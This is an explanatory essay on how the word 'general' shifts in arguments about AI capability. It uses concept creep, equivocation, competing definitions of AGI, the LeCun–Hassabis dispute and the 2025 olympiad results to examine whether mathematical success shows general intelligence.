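# Concept creep and the word "general" in claims about AI capability

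## The argument and its terms

Researchers in artificial intelligence distinguish narrow systems, which do one kind of task such as playing chess, from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can learn and work as broadly as humans can. No agreed test separates the two, so people tend to judge how close a system is to AGI from examples. If a system does something that requires broad ability in a person, they reason that the system may have broad ability too. People have used conversation as the example since the 1950s, and added competition mathematics in 2025.

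Such arguments depend heavily on the word "general", which people apply to subjects, skills and minds, not always in the same sense. Psychologists call the gradual widening of what a term covers "concept creep". Part of the dispute over AI is whether "general" has widened in this way or particular arguments just use it carelessly.

A short form of the argument from mathematics has five lines:

1. Mathematics is a general domain.
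2. The problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students, are fairly hard mathematics.
3. Large language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots, have solved such problems.
4. So large language models do well in a general domain.
5. So they are probably, or at least maybe, generally intelligent.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes as TsviBT, posted these lines on the discussion site LessWrong in September 2025, in the comments under Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025). They were his guess at what another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, had in mind. Nesov did not accept them as his view. He had already said that his claim was about how far the training methods behind the olympiad results would carry over to other technical problems.

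The five lines come from a critic, TsviBT, who put them forward tentatively and also offered Nesov a second, narrower reading. Treating them as Nesov's opinion would contribute to a straw man, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* describes as distorting an opponent's position and then refuting the distortion. The lines are worth studying as a pattern of reasoning that is easy to fall into, whoever holds it.

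The reasoning can go wrong in two ways. "General" may mean one thing when it describes mathematics and another when it describes a machine. The claim may also change from "solved some olympiad problems" in the evidence to "mastered mathematics" in the conclusion, without anyone defending the change.

### From some problems to all of them

A domain is a class of problems or tasks that people group under one name, such as chess or cooking. Tasks in the same domain may have little in common. For example, boiling rice and tempering chocolate are both cooking.

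Mastery of a domain means being able to solve every problem in it within a stated budget of time and computation. A child has mastered the times tables up to twelve if she can give any of the 144 products within, say, five seconds. Without a budget, the standard would be too easy, because she could find any product by counting beans. Similarly, once mathematicians fix the axioms and rules of proof, a program that tries every possible string of symbols will eventually find a proof of any provable statement, though it may need longer than the age of the universe.

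Partial success means solving some of the problems in a domain, however hard they are. A baker who makes flawless wedding cakes but cannot fry an egg has had partial success in cooking.

Let *M* be the set of all problems in mathematics and *S* the set that a model has solved. The olympiad results are evidence about *S*, while a claim of mastery is about every member of *M*. Calling the olympiad problems hard describes the difficulty of problems in *S*, but it leaves open how much of *M* lies outside *S*.

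The argument needs a further step to get from *S* to *M*, and none of the five lines supplies it. Logicians call such a step a suppressed premise, and an argument with one an enthymeme. Enthymemes are common in everyday speech. "It's Sunday, so the bank is shut" leaves out the premise that the bank shuts on Sundays, which is harmless because everybody knows it. The omission is a problem when the premise is doubtful and leaving it out keeps people from examining it, which was roughly TsviBT's complaint against Nesov.

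The missing premise here would be something like "whoever can solve hard problems in a domain can also solve the other problems in it, or at least those that are no harder." This is true in some domains. Someone who can lift 100 kilograms can lift 80, because weights lie along a single scale. But it is false for cooking, which is a collection of separate skills, as the baker shows. Mathematics may fall somewhere between the two, but its position is debatable and may be different for a machine than for a person. A teacher who sees a student solve an olympiad problem can reasonably assume that the student can also do fractions, because the teacher knows how people become good at olympiads, but that knowledge may not apply to a machine.

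Because the last line is hedged ("probably, or at least maybe"), the missing premise only has to hold often enough to raise the odds of the conclusion. There must still be some reason to treat the solved problems as a fair sample of the rest, just as a pollster needs some reason to think that the people who answered the phone resemble those who did not. Olympiad organisers pick problems that a gifted teenager can finish in an afternoon with school mathematics and some contest technique, so the problems are not a random sample of mathematics.

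A related mistake is to assume that what is true of a whole is true of its parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the fallacy of division and gives the example of an excellent research team, which may include an essential member who does no research. Mathematics as a whole might count as a general domain even if olympiad mathematics, one part of it, does not. In that case, a model could do very well at the IMO and the fourth line would still be false.

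### Two senses of "general"

The argument's conclusion is about general intelligence, as distinct from general competence. General competence is the ability to do a wide range of tasks across many domains, however that ability is produced. A farmer who repairs her own tractor, delivers calves, keeps the accounts and negotiates with the bank is generally competent, even if she grew up with these jobs and learned each by rote.

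General intelligence is the human capacity to learn and work in many domains for which one was not specially prepared. Suppose the farmer sells up, moves to a foreign port and within two years speaks the language and runs a shipping office. Nothing on the farm had trained her for that. She may do no more kinds of task at any one time than before, but the move is evidence that she has this capacity, which the list of farm jobs did not establish.

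Some definitions of AGI add a condition on inner workings, requiring a system to produce its behaviour in the right sort of way. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, TsviBT (2023) used the term for something that affects the world on a very large scale by the same kind of route as humanity, which is to figure out how to figure things out and then figure out a great many things. A reader with a less demanding standard could accept the fifth line where TsviBT rejects it, even if the two agree on every fact about the models.

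Equivocation is the use of one word or phrase in two senses within a single argument, so that the argument seems valid but isn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this example: death is the end of life, happiness is the end of life, and therefore death is happiness. "End" means stopping in the first premise and purpose in the second, but the identical wording makes the shift easy to miss.

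The change in meaning is harder to notice with "general" than in that example. A general hospital treats almost every kind of illness, but a surgeon who has worked in one for twenty years has not necessarily done so, because "general" describes the hospital and not the surgeon. In the five lines, "general" likewise describes first a class of problems and then a machine that has solved some of them. The word was also used in another sense at the time. Zvi quotes a commentator who called OpenAI's olympiad system a "general reasoning model", presumably meaning that the company had not built it for contests alone. A model can be general in that sense, succeed in a domain that is general in some other sense, and still lack general intelligence.

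The same post contains an equivocation that favours the sceptics. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 to some disappointment, the White House official Sriram Krishnan wrote that "imminent" AGI had effectively been proven wrong. Zvi replied that this was reasonable if "imminent" meant within six months or perhaps a year. But people were planning as though the claim meant AGI was decades away, and one underwhelming release could not support the claim in that longer sense.

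One way to stop "general" from shifting in meaning is to define a general domain at the start as one so broad that doing well in it shows wide ability. The fourth line then supports the fifth, or something close to it. But the first line now asserts that doing well in mathematics shows wide ability, which was the point in dispute, so the argument begs the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this fallacy with the argument that capital punishment is wrong because it is murder, offered to people who have not agreed that it is murder. "Doing well" would also need a fixed meaning, since a definition that is plausible for someone who can do all of mathematics may be quite implausible for someone who can do only part of it.

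These faults in the five-line argument, if they are faults, would show only that the olympiad results do not by themselves establish that language models have general intelligence. The models could still have it, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

Conversation is the other domain for which people often claim this kind of breadth. In the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell which is which. The standard worry about such tests is that a system could pass by using a lookup table, a stored list that pairs each possible input with an output, as a multiplication chart does. An imaginary table with a sensible reply to every possible conversation would pass Turing's test by retrieving answers without working anything out,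 so people who define intelligence often exclude it.

### Concept creep

The phrase "concept creep" comes from Nick Haslam, a psychologist at the University of Melbourne. *Concept Creep* (Haslam, 2016) argued that psychology's concepts of harm and pathology had widened over recent decades, using six examples: abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice. A concept expands horizontally when people apply it to a new kind of case. In Haslam's example, "refugee" once meant someone displaced by conflict and now also covers people fleeing environmental catastrophe. A concept expands vertically when people relax its criteria and apply it to milder cases.

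*Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, 2021) describes how the meaning of "bullying" broadened. Researchers in the 1970s used the word for aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and directed at someone with less power. Later writers extended it to new kinds of case, which included adults at work, shunning and online intimidation. They also extended it to milder cases, in which the act was unintended, happened only once, or had a target of equal or greater power.

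Creep is not an error in itself, and Haslam and colleagues describe benefits as well as harms. In their account, people who class negligent parenting as abuse recognise it as a problem that needs a remedy, though a very broad concept may also trivialise the worst cases. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt was more alarmed. In *The Most Dangerous Creep On Campus* (2016), he reprinted long extracts from their paper with his own comments. He thought that horizontal expansion was often quite reasonable and that most of the trouble came from vertical expansion.

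The evidence for vertical creep is weaker than the evidence for horizontal creep. Haslam and colleagues describe a computational study of about 800,000 abstracts of psychology articles from 1970 to 2018, which found that some harm concepts had broadened; "addiction", for instance, had become less tied to substances and more associated with behaviour such as gaming. On vertical creep, *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024) reports mixed findings for anxiety, depression, grief, stress and trauma. Haslam and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of studies in which clinicians diagnosed the same people under successive editions of the American psychiatric manual. It found no general loosening of the criteria between 1980 and 2013, although some diagnoses, including autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, had clearly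 widened. Many critics had been sure that the loosening was general, so an impression that a word has crept is apparently unreliable until somebody checks it.

Concept creep and equivocation are easy to confuse because both involve a word with more than one sense. Creep happens in a community over years, while equivocation happens within a single argument. Either can occur without the other. An argument can equivocate on "the end of life", where "end" can mean purpose or finish, without any recent change in the language. A word's meaning can also widen harmlessly if everyone who uses the word adopts the wider sense at the same time.

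Usually they do not move together. Haslam points out that a concept which has crept still refers to everything it referred to before. People also differ in how broadly they take a word, and Haslam and colleagues report that these differences are fairly consistent from one harm concept to the next. Because the narrow and broad senses are both in use, people can take evidence about the narrow sense and apply it to the broad one. Suppose researchers find that bullying in the 1970s sense does lasting damage. If a manager's single thoughtless remark now counts as bullying, it seems to follow that the remark does lasting damage, even though nobody has studied such remarks.

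Applying concept creep to "general" stretches Haslam's idea. His hypothesis was about concepts of harm, and his explanation for it, a rising sensitivity to harm, has no obvious bearing on how engineers describe software. The two directions of creep still apply. "General" would creep horizontally if people who had applied it to minds that can learn almost anything began applying it to school subjects or test results. It would creep vertically if they still applied it to minds but required less, such as success on some hard problems instead of the whole range. A concept can also contract. *Have the concepts of ‘anxiety’ and ‘depression’ been normalized or pathologized?* points out that, by Haslam's definition, a concept that comes to exclude its milder cases has contracted rather than crept. People who accuse AI sceptics of moving the goalposts are in effect alleging a contraction, in which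 the standard for intelligence tightens each time a machine meets it. We could find out which of these has happened only by comparing how writers used the word at different dates.

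## What "general" has been used to mean

People who write about minds and machines use "general" in at least seven senses. Some apply to subjects and others to minds, machines or sets of test scores, so a sense that fits mathematics may be meaningless when applied to a chatbot.

### Subjects

In language processing, the branch of computing that deals with text and speech, "general-domain" text is text that does not belong to one speciality. *BioBERT* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2019) took a language model that Google had trained on Wikipedia and a large collection of books, and trained it further on medical papers. It called Wikipedia and the books general and the medical papers specific. "General" here refers only to the range of subjects the text covers. Gu and colleagues later found that this breadth is not always an advantage, because a model trained from the start on medical text did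 better at medical tasks than models that had begun with general text.

A subject can also be general because people can restate problems from other fields in its terms. Computer scientists call such a translation a reduction. In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that any problem whose answers a computer can check quickly translates into the same puzzle, which is whether some choice of "true" and "false" for the variables in a logical formula makes the whole formula true. A school timetable becomes such a formula if one variable stands for "Ms Khan teaches 9B on Monday at ten", another for the same lesson at eleven, and so on, with conditions that forbid double bookings. Mathematics has a good claim to be general in this sense, since engineers describe bridges with equations, although somebody still has to do the translation.

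### Minds and test scores

Psychologists call a mental mechanism domain-general if it serves many domains. Working memory, which holds a few items in mind for a short time, is a standard example, because people use it both for mental arithmetic and for following a recipe. A mechanism that only recognised faces would be domain-specific. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that people have both specialised systems for perception and language, and central processes that can draw on anything a person knows. In this sense, "general" describes the mechanisms inside the head, which can't be inferred from broad behaviour alone, because someone might do a hundred jobs using a hundred separate mechanisms.

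The general factor, or *g*, comes from the British psychologist Charles Spearman, who noticed in 1904 that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, describe *g* as a hidden factor that expresses the variation shared by scores on different tests. They also report a long-standing objection that the statistical method behind *g* can show that a common cause would explain the pattern but cannot rule out other explanations. Some psychologists therefore treat *g* only as shorthand for the correlations.

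Spearman's factor, *g*, describes differences between people and doesn't explain why people can learn far more than cats can. If everybody had exactly the same abilities, scores would not vary and there would be no *g* to measure, but people would still have that advantage over cats.

### Whole agents

The other senses describe what a person or machine as a whole can do or learn. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts definitions of AGI by whether the machine must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by how wide the range of tasks is.

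The ability to learn new domains is the core of human general intelligence. François Chollet's 2019 definition, which Goldfeder and colleagues quote, measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills, after accounting for its prior knowledge and amount of experience. A woman who had never seen a loom and can weave passable cloth after a month has shown some of this ability, but producing a lot of cloth, as a loom does, is not enough to show it.

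A different sense of "general" is competence across the range of tasks humans can do. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". A system built with all those skills might meet this standard even if it could not learn new ones, unless learning itself counts as one of the tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues object that the definition leaves out physical tasks and that a standard tied to one species is not general.

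The most influential economic definition is in OpenAI's Charter, where AGI means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It resembles a 2005 proposal by the computer scientist Nils Nilsson to measure progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines could do acceptably. As Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out, such a definition assumes that other work matters less. It would count a babysitter reading a bedtime story but not a parent doing the same. The Charter also doesn't specify whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages.

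### The argument from mathematics under each sense

The table shows what happens to the five-line argument if "general" keeps one sense throughout. The first line is reworded where that sense does not fit a subject.

| Sense of "general" | Is the first line true? | Where the argument fails |
|---|---|---|
| Wide subject matter | No. In language processing, mathematics is a speciality, as medicine is | First line |
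| Other problems translate into it | Largely | Fourth line: translated problems may not resemble olympiad problems. Fifth line: the model may be unable to translate |
| One mechanism serves many domains | Doubtful. A specialised mechanism may be enough for olympiad problems | First line |
| Spearman's factor | Roughly, for people | Fifth line: a pattern among people may not hold among machines |
| Learning new domains | Only if nobody can do mathematics without this ability | Third line: it reports a skill after training, which may not show the learning of an unfamiliar domain |
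| Economically valuable work | No. Olympiad mathematics is a tiny part of paid work | First line |

The evidence for the entry on mechanisms comes from 2024. That year Google's AlphaProof, a specialised system that writes formal proofs, solved four of the six olympiad problems with help from a companion program for geometry. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* used this result as the baseline for 2025. In the online discussion *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, one commenter concluded from such systems that olympiad success is a weak sign of general intelligence. The inference is reasonable, but AlphaProof showed only that a specialised mechanism can solve much of an olympiad, not what mechanism OpenAI's language model used a year later.

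In remarks quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown contrasted the company's model with programs that master one narrow domain and said that it used "general-purpose techniques". An OpenAI announcement, quoted on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, called the model a general-purpose reasoning system and, in the next sentence, described it as part of the company's push towards general intelligence. These are different claims, because a tool can have many uses without being intelligent.

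A defender of the argument can use both senses of "general" without equivocating if he states the link between them. He can say that mathematics is general because other problems translate into it, and that the machine is generally competent because it can translate those problems and solve the results. He would then need evidence that the machine can do the translation. The olympiad results do not provide this, because the contest problems are already mathematical.

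### How AGI got its name

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about arms races by Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland. Gubrud (1997) used the term for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire and reason with general knowledge, and could replace human intelligence in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations, such as running a mine or planning a battle. The systems did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain. He cared that they could replace people because he thought that people, more than materials, limited how fast a country could arm.

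In that definition, "general" describes the knowledge, and the breadth of the machine comes from the clause about replacing people. Few AI researchers seem to have noticed the paper. The phrase spread after a second, apparently independent, invention, which *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, dates to about 2002. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines with broad abilities, provisionally titled "Real AI". Goertzel thought that title too controversial and asked friends for a better one. Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel dates the book to 2005, while IBM gives 2007. He learned of Gubrud's paper some years after adopting the phrase.

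Goertzel avoided "strong AI", the name that the futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred, because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed an insult to programs such as the chess computer Deep Blue, and because philosophers already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines have minds. He liked that Legg's phrase echoed the *g* factor, although *g* concerns how people differ from one another and the book was about what a machine might be able to do. Goertzel also saw a weakness in "general". He wrote that no real intelligence is totally general, though some are more general than others, and he later proposed a formal definition that separates how general an intelligence is from how much of it there is.

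The new name was also a criticism of the field. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains that researchers adopted the name because they thought colleagues had become absorbed in single tasks such as chess and had lost sight of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who was also working in AI at the time, considered the name pejorative. She thought it divided researchers into those doing meaningful work and those wasting their time, even though some of the narrow work later proved useful to everybody.

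OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, and The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported the new wording that month. Like Gubrud, the company defined AGI by the work it could take over from people. Its standard was looser on breadth, since it required only "most" valuable work, while Gubrud's machines had to be usable in "essentially any" phase of industrial or military operations. It was stricter on quality, because the machines had to outperform people, and Gubrud required only that they be good enough to use in a person's place.

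Less than a year later, *The OpenAI Mission*, by OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, restated the definition with "automated systems" in place of "highly autonomous systems". They may not have intended a change, but the new wording is weaker if we take it literally, since an automated car wash, for example, is not autonomous in any significant way.

### Bars that fell and bars that rose

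The standard for "general" has fallen most clearly on physical work. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". Robots continued to struggle with doorknobs and laundry. Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world when researchers saw that these difficulties would continue. The term came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then of whatever a person can do at a computer connected to the internet.

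Not everyone accepted the narrower standard. Some writers still use the coffee test, often credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, which requires a machine to enter a stranger's kitchen and make a pot of coffee. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues criticise a 2023 proposal from Google DeepMind for excluding physical tasks without explaining why, when such tasks seem no harder to define than mental ones. Dropping physical tasks from the standard is vertical creep in Haslam's terms. Mitchell's account comes from an informed observer, but nobody seems to have checked it by counting how writers used the term in different years.

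By the winter of 2025–26, the heads of two leading companies were using the term "AGI" so differently that one treated it as already achieved and the other as remote. A Medley of Potpourri's *Artificial general intelligence* (2026), a blog post and so a weak source, quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying in December 2025 that "AGI kinda went whooshing by". In January, Hassabis said at Davos that existing systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026). Their companies' models competed on much the same tasks, so the disagreement probably had more to do with what each man meant by the term than with differences between their systems.

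Standards for machine intelligence have also risen. Once a machine can do something that seemed to need intelligence, people stop counting it as intelligence, a pattern historians of computing call the AI effect. Pamela McCorduck described it in *Machines Who Think* (1979), and the computer scientist Larry Tesler summarized it by saying that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Chess is the usual example. Many people had regarded it as a high point of human thought, but after Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, people commonly said that the machine merely calculated.

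Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, has described this kind of shift in his own thinking. In The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, he says he would probably have called today's models AGI if someone had shown them to him seven years ago. He does not call them AGI now, because they still cannot learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs.

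Such changes can have a more charitable explanation than goalpost-moving. A person may value chess as evidence of broad ability without thinking that intelligence consists of playing chess. When a machine plays superbly and can do nothing else, that person learns that the evidence was poor and stops relying on it, but their idea of broad ability has not changed.

We can tell the two apart by checking whether the missing ability was already part of the standard. Vinyals's first item was, since Gubrud's 1997 definition required machines to acquire knowledge. Vinyals's second item looks more like a new demand, because most people never produce a scientific breakthrough and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence.

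### LeCun and Hassabis

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was Meta's best-known AI researcher until he left at the end of 2025, has objected to the word "general" for years. He wrote in a Facebook post, reproduced in Choe's *AGI vs. Human-Level AI* (2022), that there is no such thing as AGI because even humans are specialised. He said of AGI at Columbia University, "I hate that term", and proposed "Advanced Machine Intelligence" instead, according to Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun asks how AIs will match and exceed human-level intelligence*.

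In December 2025 LeCun went further on a podcast and called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* gives his reasoning. He argues that people use "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to humans. His example is chess, where people lack the memory to search many lines of play and machines beat them easily.

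Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he argued that a general system could, in principle, learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and he thought brains and large AI models were approximately general in this sense. He found it more remarkable that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess than that Magnus Carlsen, the world's best player, falls short of perfect play.

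LeCun and his co-authors replied in the February 2026 paper by Goldfeder and colleagues. They used Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of "universal intelligence" as the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment. They interpreted Hassabis's "general intelligence" as the ability to adapt to any computable task, given time and resources. They argued that humans have neither, because finite memory, time and attention limit people to a tiny fraction of possible problems, and that people do not notice the rest.

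A small calculation supports the claim that humans can learn only a sliver of all possible tasks. Suppose a task is to apply a rule that answers yes or no to any string of twenty binary digits. There are 2²⁰ such strings, a little over a million, and each can receive either answer. The number of possible rules is therefore 2 raised to the power 1,048,576, which has more than 300,000 digits. Almost none of these rules has a pattern, so the only way to learn a typical one is to memorise about a million answers. No person could do that for more than a tiny fraction of the rules.

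It is less clear that this matters. Nobody wants to learn the patternless rules, and a mind that can't learn them is not narrow the way a chess program is. The same reply applies to the "no free lunch" theorem, which Goldfeder and colleagues also cite. It proves that no search method beats any other on average across all possible problems, most of which are also patternless. Chess and echolocation are better examples, because they have structure and people are still bad at them. But being weak at particular tasks is compatible with great breadth, as with a decathlete, who usually loses to a specialist in every event.

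Hassabis's version has the opposite fault, because without a limit on time and memory, a very simple program comes close to meeting it. It tries every possible program in turn, giving each more time on every pass, until one reproduces the data. This would be useless in practice. An ability to learn anything "in principle" therefore does little to distinguish people from ordinary computers. It also makes his "general" close in meaning to "universal", and he accused LeCun of confusing the two.

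LeCun and Hassabis didn't need an absolute standard of generality. They could probably both accept Goertzel's comparative standard, on which some intelligences are more general than others. It allows that people can learn far more kinds of thing than any other animal, but far fewer than all the things that are computable. A commenter on *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, noticed that LeCun had earlier said he expected machines to eventually surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent, which would meet most people's definition of AGI. The discussion also includes a reasonable, purely terminological objection close to LeCun's own position, that "AGI" is misleading and "human-level AI" would be a better name.

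LeCun's actual objection also seems to be largely about the word, although Goldfeder and colleagues conclude from it that developers should build specialised systems. In LeCun's usage, the conclusion of the argument from mathematics would be false of every machine and every person, whatever happened at the olympiad.

### Loaded names

In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), Drew McDermott, a computer scientist then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned his colleagues about "wishful mnemonics". A mnemonic here is the name a programmer gives to part of a program. A programmer who calls a procedure UNDERSTAND may come to believe that it understands, even though she hasn't shown that it does. He advised naming it something like G0034 and then trying to convince people that G0034 did some understanding.

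One of McDermott's examples was the General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon built in the late 1950s. The program could solve logic puzzles once somebody had put them into the right form. McDermott thought its name had caused a lot of needless excitement, and that "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher" would have been more accurate.

In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Mitchell extended the warning to tests. Researchers had named one set of language exercises the General Language Understanding Evaluation. When programs scored above the human baseline on it, the name made it easy to conclude that they understood language in general better than people do. But programs can sometimes do well on such exercises by using statistical shortcuts.

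Minsky identified a different problem with words such as "consciousness", which he called suitcase words because people pack many separate things into them and then treat them as one. Unlike a wishful mnemonic, which may have a clear meaning that is false of the program, a suitcase word may be true of a program in one sense and false in another, so people can argue over it for years without disagreeing about the program. "General" was a wishful mnemonic for Newell, Shaw and Simon's puzzle solver, and it has become a suitcase word in "artificial general intelligence".

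Mitchell told Scientific American that terms like "AGI" influence how people think about AI systems. The article itself speculates that if AGI had been called something like "advanced complex information processing", people might be slower to treat machines as human or to fear an AI apocalypse. An experimenter could test this by describing the same system to different groups under different names.

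The usual reply is that young sciences have to work with vague words. Darwin remarked in *On the Origin of Species* (1859) that no definition of "species" had satisfied all naturalists, yet every naturalist knew vaguely what he meant by it. Darwin did well enough with the term, and a strict definition fixed in 1800 might have included the mistaken claim that species never change. Goertzel similarly lists the faults of the term "AGI" but says he likes it well enough. It helped researchers who wanted broadly capable machines find one another, even without a sharp boundary.

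Blili-Hamelin and colleagues defend the lack of agreement for a different reason. They hold that "intelligence" is partly a term of approval, like "health", so people with different values will define it differently even when they agree on the facts. If they are right, further research alone will not remove the vagueness, even as the field matures.

Both defences work best when little depends on the exact boundary. Darwin could discuss finches without settling what a species was, but a law that protects endangered species has to list them. The computer scientist Pei Wang makes the same point about AGI in Scientific American, arguing that no regulation could fit all of the current definitions. An argument that moves from a general domain to a general intelligence also needs a precise definition.

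## The case that hard mathematics shows general ability

Vladimir Nesov's argument is more about training methods than about any particular model. He called a domain general if the "mental moves" it requires are not too unusual. He granted that school mathematics with olympiad extras is a fairly narrow toolkit, but he thought other technical problems need larger toolkits of much the same kind. He concluded that methods that can train a model to win at the olympiad are probably close to methods that would work for many of those problems.

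Suppose a coach turns beginners into champion rowers. Her success is some evidence that her methods would also work for cyclists, because both sports need endurance and strong legs, but it is no evidence that any of her rowers can ride a bicycle. Nesov's claim is like the one about the coach's methods, while the five-line argument is like the one about her rowers. Nesov's claim does not require any model to have mastered mathematics, but it requires other technical work to resemble mathematics in the relevant way.

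Nesov's main evidence that olympiad problems resemble other technical problems is how people mark the work. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to a model's better attempts at problems, so somebody or something has to judge which attempts were better. This is easy if the answer is a number. But an olympiad answer is a proof in ordinary language, which a marker has to read and assess, and Nesov pointed out that most technical problems are like this. An engineer's plan for a drainage system has no answer key either. If developers can train a model to write good proofs, they may be able to train it to write good drainage plans.

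The resemblance is only partial. Competent mathematicians who read the same olympiad proof nearly always agree on whether it is valid, and can do so in an afternoon, but engineers may not learn that a drainage plan was bad until the next flood.

Nesov also took the olympiad results as evidence that models of about the current scale (their size and the amount of computation used to train them) might be almost large enough to serve as the core of an AGI, which had been much less clear before. Another commenter replied that language models might be unable to become AGI at any scale, in which case the results would provide little evidence about the scale required.

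### Unseen obstacles

Nesov accepted that important gaps might remain, but he objected to the habit of always suspecting a crucial obstacle that nobody can yet observe. At some point no such obstacle will be left, and a person with this habit would not notice. He wanted predictions about AGI to depend on some kind of observable evidence.

Suppose a sceptic is 80% confident that language models face some fundamental obstacle. She thinks a model had a 20% chance of winning a gold medal in 2025 if the obstacle exists and a 60% chance if it doesn't. After the medal, her confidence in the obstacle should fall to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.12), or about 57%. To stay at 80%, she would have to think the medal was equally likely either way. That can be reasonable if the obstacle is, for example, an inability to learn on the job, which a two-day exam may not test. But she should then be able to name some other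 result that would change her mind.

Many forecasters had not expected the medal. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that specialists had put the chance of gold by 2025 at 8.6%, and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, at 2.3%. They had good reason to revise their views about AI and mathematics. Whether they should also have revised their views about general intelligence depends on how closely they thought the two were connected.

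In the same discussion, a commenter agreed with Nesov that nobody could rule out AGI at roughly the current scale, but warned against expecting it by default. The sceptic in the example likewise gives a 57% chance that the obstacle is real, so she can't rule out that it is imaginary. Nesov's argument is a reason for her to change that estimate, but how far depends on numbers he did not supply.

Nesov conceded that existing models were "clearly non-AGI" because they lacked continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training. Harder problems can take years and require specialised new ideas, which a person learns along the way. A model can imitate this by keeping a very long record of its work in view, but Nesov thought this did not work very well. He hoped developers could instead retrain a model automatically as it worked. He thought it was unknown how hard this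 would be, because researchers had only recently begun to treat it as a major problem.

One reply was that efficient continual learning "sounds a lot like AGI", so AGI could still be far off even if continual learning is the only missing piece. This seems right, because the ability to keep learning is a large part of what "general" was supposed to mean.

### The olympiad results of July 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems worth seven points each. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model and an advanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think each solved five of them and scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal that year. The olympiad's coordinators marked Google's answers by the same criteria they used for students. OpenAI recruited three former medallists to mark its answers, so its marking was less independent.

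OpenAI's model gave no answer to the sixth problem. Scientific American, which interviewed Alex Wei and Sheryl Hsu from the OpenAI team, treated this as progress on hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods with confidence. Leaving the problem unanswered at least suggests that the model could detect that it had not found a solution.

Both companies described their methods as broad. Wei said OpenAI had relied on general-purpose reinforcement learning and giving the model more computation while it worked, rather than on narrow techniques for the task. Google's model worked in ordinary language from start to finish, whereas the year before, people had to translate the problems into a formal language for AlphaProof. The change supports Nesov's view, since most technical problems do not come in a formal language.

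Some of the preparation was still specific to mathematics. Google gave its model a curated collection of worked solutions and some hints on how to approach olympiad problems. Wei belonged to an OpenAI team called MathGen, which began preparing for the contest only a few months beforehand. That short preparation suggests that most of the method already existed, but a company that wanted similar results in another field, such as drainage, might still need a team dedicated to it.

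### The record since the olympiad

AI models soon solved much harder mathematics. FrontierMath is a collection of math problems from the research institute Epoch AI, and its hardest tier, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning its scores no longer separated the best models.

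The two scores are not strictly comparable. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems, in an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. But the corrections can't explain most of the rise. Even if 42% of Tier 4 had been faulty and the best model of 2025 had in fact answered every faulty problem correctly, its score would have been only about 47%.

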